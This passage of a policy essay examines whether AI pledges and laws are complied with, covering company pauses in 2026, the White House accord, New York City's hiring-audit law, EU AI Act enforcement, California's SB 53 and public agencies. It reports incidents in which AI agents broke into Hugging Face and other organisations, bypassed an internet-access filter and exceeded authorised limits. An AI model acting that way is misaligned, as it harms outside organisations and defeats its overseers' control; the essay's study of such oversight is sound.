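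Without a penalty, a developer does best by signing the pledge, letting its partner slow down, and then racing. The simulations use a penalty of 1, which cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer. If punishing a cheat slows the partner just as much, some cheats survive. Almost as important as the penalty is that developers willing to sign also skip precautions when their rival refuses, so a developer can't refuse to sign and then race against a slow opponent.

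In the White House and Seoul pledges, companies promised to act safely whatever their rivals did, and nobody could slow down a company that broke its word, although it might lose some reputation or face a lawsuit over a misleading promise. Anthropic's new policy is closer to the model in one respect, since it takes account of what competitors do. The statements in which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026 are also closer in this respect because, as the Future of Life Institute points out, they would apply only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, verifiably stopped too. The graders treat such conditions as backsliding. In the model, conditions help make a pledge work, but only together with a penalty, and these statements don't include one.

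The model assumes that partners notice every breach, which outsiders to a real AI company can't do. More seriously, it assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. The finding that skipping precautions is best for everyone when the risk is below 33% therefore applies only to developers. If the public suffered too, a much smaller risk would justify precautions, and developers that refused to sign would be a danger to others.

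### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work while competitors carried on. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for deployment. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).

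Anthropic had a similar problem. It disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

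OpenAI went further in September. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press instead links the pause to incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

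The August pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Shelving the next model probably hurt the company more, especially as Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI let its closest rival gain an advantage, which Kaplan had said a company couldn't promise to do.

Pledges explain some of the companies' decisions to pause work. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the danger level it calls "Critical". Reuters reports in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in hacking, and that it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. This is how the framework is supposed to work. But Anthropic, which six months earlier had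 withdrawn its broad promise to pause, also paused some of its training, so a pledge can't have been essential for a company to pause.

The incidents are a better explanation, because their timing fits. Both companies had seen their own systems attack real organisations, so they knew it could happen. This made q, the added chance of a harm in the earlier inequality, look much larger. Stopping was also in their own interest, since a developer that can't keep an agent inside a test can't sell it with much confidence. They might well have paused even if they had promised nothing.

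Fear of regulation is harder to assess. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reports in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission gained its powers to fine developers on 2 August, and a Senate investigation of OpenAI followed in September. But President Trump had rejected new guardrails for AI by 14 September, so a strict federal law looked unlikely when OpenAI made its largest pause later that month. OpenAI had also called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, which doesn't suggest that it was pausing to prevent them. The biotechnology companies of the 1970s faced a more serious threat from Congress.

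The companies' own announcements are the main source for all of these pauses. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed how much work stopped, and any pauses they did not disclose are missing from the record.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The summer's incidents also led to new promises. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see how it behaves, whereas Wang and colleagues had only public documents. Amodei also proposed that the industry coordinate its pace, but Anthropic did not commit to slowing down alone.

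On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All the companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit explains in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026).

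Having an auditor is an improvement on the unmonitored commitments of 2023, but how much of one depends on whether auditors can publish their findings and what happens to companies that fail. Auditors can also measure a company only against existing rules, and Gallagher argues that checking a developer against a framework written to be easy to pass would achieve little.

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reports in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord has an official in charge of it, but it includes no penalty for Clayton to impose on a company that breaks it.

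## AI laws that bind companies: New York City, the European Union and California

Unlike the White House accord, some AI rules carry legal penalties. New York City has had such a law since July 2023, California's took effect in January 2026, and the European Union gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models that August. The New York City law covers hiring software rather than catastrophic risk, but it has the longest record, and the problems of measuring compliance with it also arise with frontier models.

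### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks applicants for jobs or promotions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (*Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026), an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

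The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.7 complies as long as it publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

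Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 Cornell students to look for these documents as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023 the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings, then emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit (5%) and 12 had posted a notice (4%).

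The study can't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if the tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its own staff. Two employers could therefore use the same software while the law covers only one of them. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and the law gives outsiders no way to challenge that decision.

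Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law does not cover its software, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. The students would also have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. The researchers therefore knew how many employers had complied but not how many had to. The 18 audits would mean a compliance rate of 90% if 20 of the 391 employers had been using covered tools, but only 9% if 200 had been.

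The employers' replies are inconclusive. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. The law changed that employer's behaviour, but a count of posted audits would not show the change.

Employers also have a reason to hide a bad audit, because job applicants and federal regulators could use it as evidence of discrimination. The city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 for a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. The threat of damages (D), which encouraged compliance in the inequality used earlier, discourages it here because publishing the audit makes a lawsuit more likely.

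Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before their study began, though it may simply have stopped using the tool. This is what one would expect to see if employers were hiding bad results, but it does not prove that they are.

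More audits have appeared since. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every one they could find up to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The number of employers who should have published an audit is still unknown, so these totals don't show whether compliance is high or low.

### What the city's reviewers missed

The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and published the results in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the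 auditors, the data and methods, and whether the company had posted the results properly. (Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.)

The city found 31 of the 32 companies (97%) compliant. The comptroller found 17 potential violations, so as few as 15 companies (47%) may have been compliant if each was at a different company. Both reviews covered the same companies under the same rules, and differed only in how careful the reviewers were.

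Compliance among employers in general was probably worse than both figures indicate. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits, so neither review covered employers that had posted nothing. The 1987 survey of biosafety committees had the same weakness, since it reached only companies that had registered.

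The city relied mainly on complaints to find breaches, but when the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer. Applicants also have little basis for a complaint unless they know that software rejected them and that the law covers it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. That reliance somewhat weakens its first claim, since an agency that doesn't look for violations won't have much evidence of them. Limited resources also only partly explain the reliance on complaints, because the department didn't use its enforcement workbook and rarely consulted the city's technology office. It accepted most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined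 to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the comptroller had found.

### The EU's rules and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these duties, which began on 2 August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. A developer whose model could pose large-scale risks, which the Act calls systemic risks, must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from cyberattack. Releasing a model under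 an open licence doesn't exempt the developer from these extra duties.

The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, so until then a missing document is a breach only if the model was released after the duties began.

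The Act sets out what developers must achieve but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which 13 independent experts drew up and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the code, while other developers must show this another way.

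Signing the code makes enforcement more predictable for companies, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported an expectation that signatories would also face less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that refused to sign the White House or Seoul pledges lost only some goodwill, but a developer that refuses to sign the code must still obey the law and gives up the easiest way to prove that it does.

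Most of the large Western developers signed the code. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, and the Commission's list now has 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused, claiming that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

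Mistral had signed the voluntary pledge at Seoul but then published no safety framework, and it later failed the Future of Life Institute's index. Its decision to sign the European code suggests that a pledge backed by law attracts companies that didn't act on a purely voluntary one. But Mistral is French and can't easily avoid European law, and signing the code doesn't show that it will comply.

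Lighter scrutiny for signatories could also distort the record of breaches. If the Commission spends most of its time on companies that did not sign, it will find most breaches there, even if signatories break the rules just as often. Anyone comparing the two groups will need to know how closely the Commission examined each.

### Five summaries in the first months

The training-data summary is the easiest European duty for outsiders to check, because the developer has to publish it. In July 2025 the Commission provided a six-page template for the summary, which covers public datasets, licensed data, content collected from websites, user data and data generated by other AI models. Copyright holders are meant to use the summary to find out whether a developer may have trained on their work.

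Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for all summaries that developers had published by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. They found five, none from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models by then.

This number is very low, but it isn't a compliance rate, because nobody has published a full list of the models that needed a summary by January. A developer could also argue that an updated model is legally still the old one and has until August 2027. Still, the law leaves developers much less room to exempt themselves than New York's leaves employers, since a company that releases a new general-purpose model in Europe can hardly deny having one.

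Blankvoort and colleagues built a checklist of 242 questions to judge whether a summary is clear, complete, consistent, correct, easy to find and easy to understand, partly to catch what they call "bad faith" summaries, in which a developer leaves sections blank or fills them with vague text. A developer that publishes one would appear compliant in a simple count but might still be in breach. Blankvoort and colleagues had reason to expect such summaries, because an earlier study of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face had found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, which is voluntary, and that the pages varied greatly in content.

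By contrast, the largest AI developers have mostly published their safety documents, but outsiders can't tell whether the companies follow them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, cited by Gallagher and guided by more than 100 experts, found that the effectiveness of companies' safety frameworks remained uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

Developers' incentives plausibly explain the gap between the two kinds of document. A safety framework helps a developer's reputation and can be written in general terms, while a training-data summary offers the developer little and may help copyright holders sue it. The legal duty to disclose, like New York's bias audits, requires companies to supply evidence against themselves, and until August 2026 the Commission couldn't fine companies that refused.

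### The Commission's first requests

In late August 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers, the Commission sent two sets of formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The first set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in informal talks with the Commission. These companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

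The requests are binding. A company that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as a company that breaks the underlying rules. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model, order changes, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU.

The safety requests followed the incidents of the summer. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was concerned about OpenAI models that had used websites and communication channels against the company's internal rules. A spokesman said it was high time for developers to put their affairs in order. On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, along with several Chinese companies she did not identify. OpenAI and Anthropic received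 formal requests even though both had signed the code.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48. Its requests show that, a year after the duty began, it could find more than 30 companies without a published summary. That makes it seem less likely that a poor search explains why only five summaries were found in January. The requests don't establish that any company broke the law.

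The Commission is also improving its chances of finding breaches. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the Commission added 38 people to its AI Office and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a form for users to report suspected violations. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain formally about that model's developer. The Commission is preparing secure facilities to test advanced models itself, which would make it less dependent on what developers choose to reveal.

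The European Commission has so far depended a good deal on the companies it regulates. OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their summer incidents before the public knew, and officials described this as voluntary. That counts in the companies' favour, but it also means that the Commission learned of the most serious known incidents from the companies responsible. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls informal talks its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where talks are not enough. The FDA took a similar approach to missing trial results and never collected a fine. The Commission has a stronger record of punishing large companies, and in July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Its threats are therefore more credible than the FDA's were, even though it is new to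 enforcing the AI Act.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026).

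If compliance means having a published framework, the large American developers do well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI had all published one by December 2025. But they did so before SB 53 took effect, and most had already promised to at Seoul, so the frameworks can't be credited to the law. The law may stop the companies from withdrawing them later, which would be a benefit, though a hard one to observe.

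It is much harder to establish whether companies follow the frameworks. They send incident reports to a state office, and outsiders can't tell from a company's website whether it reported everything it should have. The best-documented dispute about conduct arose within six weeks of the law taking effect, because OpenAI's own safety report contained information its critics could use.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

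OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, which has also been a violation of California law since January.

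OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It agreed that the wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (roughly, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human help).

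The Midas Project thinks high cybersecurity risk is enough to trigger the safeguards, while OpenAI thinks the model must also have long-range autonomy. But Gallagher points out that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, then, the safeguards depend on a condition that the company can't reliably test for, and the company alone decides whether a model meets it.

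OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", which makes OpenAI's position a little awkward. The description makes the question of long-range autonomy more pressing than it would be for a simple chatbot, though it doesn't prove such autonomy, since a model can work for a long time with a person supervising it.

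Gallagher, who works for the Midas Project, adds that OpenAI says in the safety report's introduction that it is activating the associated safeguards, but concedes on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. She also cites two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, who concluded that the wording was unambiguous. They may be right, but only California's Attorney General can bring a case, and a court would then have to interpret a document that OpenAI did not write with a court in mind. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model's release.

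OpenAI also gave its clarification just when it needed it. If a company could say what its promise meant at each release, it would find that promise hard to break. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days, so the legal position may depend on whether the safety report explained an existing rule or made a new one.

### Why the law may reward vague promises

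SB 53 requires a developer to write down which safety tests it will run and then to follow what it wrote. This turns a voluntary pledge into a legal duty, and legislators don't have to know which tests to require. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher quotes, considers this a strength of the law because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to set good standards.

The difficulty is that the developer now has a reason to promise less. Suppose that two developers skip the same safety test, and that each has a 30% chance of facing a case. The first had promised to run the test before every release, so a court is 90% likely to find a breach. The second had written that it "may" run the test where appropriate, and a court is only 5% likely to find one. At the maximum penalty, the expected fines are

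First developer: 0.30 × 0.90 × $1,000,000 = $270,000

Second developer: 0.30 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $15,000

The two developers pose the same danger to the public, but the one with the clearer promise expects to pay 18 times as much. It could have reduced its expected payment by $255,000 by writing a vaguer framework.

Anthropic's conduct fits this prediction. It publicly supported SB 53, but met the law's requirements with a second, less detailed framework and kept the promises in its more detailed policy voluntary. Keeping two documents had an advantage, because Anthropic might have dropped the detailed policy if it had been limited to one.

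However, California's law mostly fails to prevent vague frameworks, and though it may give companies another reason to write them, it is probably not the main one. Companies were already writing "may consider" when their frameworks were purely voluntary, and a fine of $1 million is small for any of them. They also have a reason to make firm commitments, since customers and staff may trust a company less if it commits to nothing. Anthropic gave competition, not fear of the Attorney General, as its reason for dropping the pause.

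Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies write the standards, as in accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit overseen by a federal regulator, sets the rules for American companies' accounts. AI has no equivalent yet. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them. A developer that expects Congress to override SB 53 has less reason to spend money on complying with it.

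Other states have nevertheless followed California. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers, which is not yet fully in force.

### Clarity, detection and penalty

The three laws are weak in different places.

| | New York City | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
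| What the company decides for itself | Whether its tool is covered | How to meet duties that the law and the code describe | What its safety framework requires |
| Main ways to find a breach | Complaints and a few reviews of posted audits | Binding requests, model evaluations, incident reports and whistleblowers | Incident reports, published documents and outside critics |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

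New York City's rule is clear about what an audit must contain, but employers can decide that they don't need one. California's law is hard for the largest developers to avoid, but they can choose what it requires of them. European developers have less freedom to decide whether the law applies to them or what it requires, although phrases such as "sufficiently detailed" are open to interpretation.

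The fines are not proportional to the danger. An employer in New York that failed to post a bias audit for two years could in theory owe $1,095,000. California's maximum is $1 million for one violation by a developer whose model might help cause a catastrophe. The difference between California and Europe is much larger. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in the spring of 2026, so a European fine of 3% of revenue would be about $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum.

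Detection matters at least as much. New York City's department received few complaints and found only one problem among 32 companies, which looked like good compliance, but a separate check showed that this record was misleading. A lack of penalties in California would be equally hard to interpret. It could mean that developers follow their frameworks, that the frameworks require so little that they are hard to violate, or that the Attorney General doesn't know what happens inside the companies.

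Europe will soon offer a better test, because the training-data summaries are public and companies had to publish them for a year before they could be fined for not doing so. If many of the companies that received requests in August publish summaries within a few months, the legal duty alone can't be the reason, since they had ignored it for a year. They may have feared a fine, or the request itself may have been enough, as it was for most of the NIH scientists who had missed their deadlines for reporting trial results.

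## Public agencies and publicly funded AI laboratories

Few studies directly compare companies and public laboratories on AI safety. Governments and universities train few of the most capable models, so studies of safety frameworks rarely include them. Some evidence comes from government agencies that must follow AI rules, from the few publicly funded developers, and from a safety condition that the US government attached to research grants as part of its AI policy. The agencies mostly use AI rather than develop it, so their record is only indirect evidence of how a public laboratory would behave if it trained a frontier model.

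### US agencies and their AI orders

In 2019 and 2020 President Trump issued two executive orders on AI, and Congress passed the AI in Government Act. All three bind federal agencies. Their 45 requirements include publishing plans for regulating AI and listing the agencies' own uses of it. For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) looked in late 2022 for public evidence that the government had carried out each one.

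Researchers could confirm that the US government had carried out only about a quarter of the requirements they examined. (The paper's text counts 11, but its percentages imply 12.) The government had missed seven, and the researchers couldn't determine the status of the other 26, some of which may have been carried out in private. The government met none of the four requirements with deadlines in the AI in Government Act. For example, it had not estimated how many AI specialists each agency needed.

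Only five of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had done so. The figure of 41 is uncertain because the government never said which agencies the order requiring the plans covered, and the researchers got no answer when they asked. The five include the Department of Energy, whose plan had "None" written in every section. The health department's plan, by contrast, listed 11 statutes that gave it some power over AI.

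The inventories of AI uses are better evidence. Of 220 agencies that may have had to publish one, 168 (76%) had not, but many of them might not have used AI. Lawrence and colleagues therefore checked 49 agencies that an earlier report had identified as using or experimenting with machine learning, and found that 23 (47%) had published no inventory. The researchers who studied New York's hiring law had no comparable list of known users.

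Some published inventories were incomplete. Customs and Border Protection matches travellers' faces at the border with a system that was missing from its department's inventory. The system has its own public website, so the omission looks more like disorganisation than concealment.

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of expertise and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They cite an estimate that 60% of new machine learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2% into government. They also acknowledge that agencies may have ignored the second order because Trump signed it weeks before leaving office. Agencies faced no fine for ignoring any of these rules, so p·S in the earlier inequality was close to zero.

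Publicity seems to have helped. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. All but one of the agencies that published an inventory were subject to a law that gives the White House budget office more authority over their finances. NIH's grantees had likewise posted many of their missing trial results during an audit.

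### The deadline for high-impact AI

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a rule that deals more directly with safety. Memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact AI", OMB's term for AI that could significantly affect the public. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, train the staff who operate them, and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't do this must stop using the system. Agencies had 365 days to comply and must disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

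The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet it and checked their published inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table shows the clearest results.

| Agency | High-impact uses after the deadline | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 in use | Completed every compliance entry and withdrew four other systems from use |
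| Labor | 1 | Says all required practices are in place |
| NASA | 1 | Monitoring unfinished and no independent review |
| State | 2 | No information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 in use | Some requirements unmet |
| Energy | None in use | Reclassified both of its high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Not updated | No public update and no reply |

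These results don't give a compliance rate, because an agency that fills in every entry may still have tested its systems badly. NASA's spokesperson said that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, although NASA's own inventory listed unfinished work. Homeland Security gave no update. It has one of the most controversial systems, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing their faces. Two government shutdowns had disrupted the department's work, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

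Agencies also decide for themselves which systems are high-impact, much as New York's employers decide whether the hiring law covers them. The Department of Energy's two reclassified uses were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The reclassification may well have been right, since an office assistant isn't normally used to make important decisions about members of the public, but it also exempted the laboratory from the required precautions.

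The rule did change some behaviour. Veterans Affairs stopped using four systems, and Labor says it paused or discontinued any that fell short. Four is a small number compared with the 90 that Veterans Affairs kept, but dropping a tool, unlike publishing a plan, requires an agency to give up something of value.

### The UK's transparency records

In Britain, the same public bodies can be compared under a voluntary standard and a mandatory one. In November 2021 the government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. It was voluntary until February 2024, when the government announced that ministries would have to use it. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the details that December. According to the UK government's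 *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the requirement also covers other central bodies that serve the public directly, while the standard is only recommended for the wider public sector.

The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that there were 59 ATRS records by May 2025. Public bodies had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months, so about six dated from the first two and a half years. The total had reached 125 by April 2026, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus* has since counted 136 records from 73 public bodies.

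The growth is too fast to come only from departments using more algorithms. It suggests that a mandate can work without fines, since the British rule is government policy rather than a statute, and a ministry that publishes nothing faces no penalty. But staff also followed up on the mandate. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting doesn't mean teams will submit their records immediately, so her team drew up a plan for working with departments. NIH's reminders to its own scientists had a similar purpose.

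The government also promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every departmental tool it had identified by March 2025 as covered by the rules. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website that promotes the standard, reports that the government did so. By that measure compliance was 100%, but that figure excludes tools the government overlooked or departments adopted later. Nobody seems to have compared the records with an independent list, as Lawrence and colleagues did in the United States.

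### Apertus, a public model under European law

Apertus is a language model built by two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the AI Act applies to any developer, public or private, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes the first version of the model, which has up to 70 billion parameters (learned numbers) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The team used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. It applied opt-outs registered by January 2025 to copies collected in earlier years, so it also discarded text whose owners had not yet objected when it was collected. The team also did not train the model to predict a small share of the tokens, so that it would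 not learn to recite long passages.

The developers released the model with its training code, data preparation scripts and intermediate versions, so outsiders can check much of what they claim. The European Open Source AI Index lists the weights and training code as available and the documentation as good.

Apertus 1.5 went on the EU market on 14 July 2026. Its developers published the training-data summary that the AI Act requires, in a version dated 17 July, before the European Commission could fine anyone. The summary, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), lists the main datasets with their licences and states that the developers used no commercially licensed data, private datasets or user data. It confirms that they used crawled and AI-generated data but gives no details about either. It also states that they have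 not signed the EU's code of practice, so a count of signatures would miss this laboratory's compliance with the law.

Several large companies were slower. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Open Future complained in December 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models in Europe without a meaningful summary. Companies have since begun to catch up. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AI Accountability Lab assessed 39 summaries and found 20 missing when the Commission gained its powers in August 2026. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has a larger count of 80 summaries and 46 models without one. If each summary covers one model, just over a third of the models lacked a summary in both counts. The summaries the lab graded in August averaged about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. Maynard, who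 collects the summaries on his blog, now lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that have published one.

Apertus shows that public laboratories do not always comply less, but its developers probably have less to lose from openness than a company does. They sell no product that a competitor could copy, and publishing data and methods is a normal part of academic work. A company may have confidential licences to protect, and a summary that improves a university's reputation (r) may expose a company to copyright claims (D). European law also exempts developers who use a free and open-source licence from some duties, as *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains.

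However, openness meant giving up training data that a less careful developer would have kept. The team also had resources that few university laboratories have. It used up to 4,096 specialised chips at the national supercomputing centre, and its advisers included two people from Vischer, a Swiss law firm. This fits the evidence from clinical trials, where sponsors with more experience, and probably more specialist staff, did better at reporting.

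The case is also highly unrepresentative, because a laboratory that builds a model to demonstrate compliance will comply better than average. The developers set out to show that a model could respect data owners' rights, and they named theirs with the Latin word for "open".

Nor does good documentation of data establish that a model is safe. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus on safety benchmarks, but warn that it can still produce toxic or false text and needs more testing before anyone deploys it. The model is also too small for the strictest rules. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

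6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

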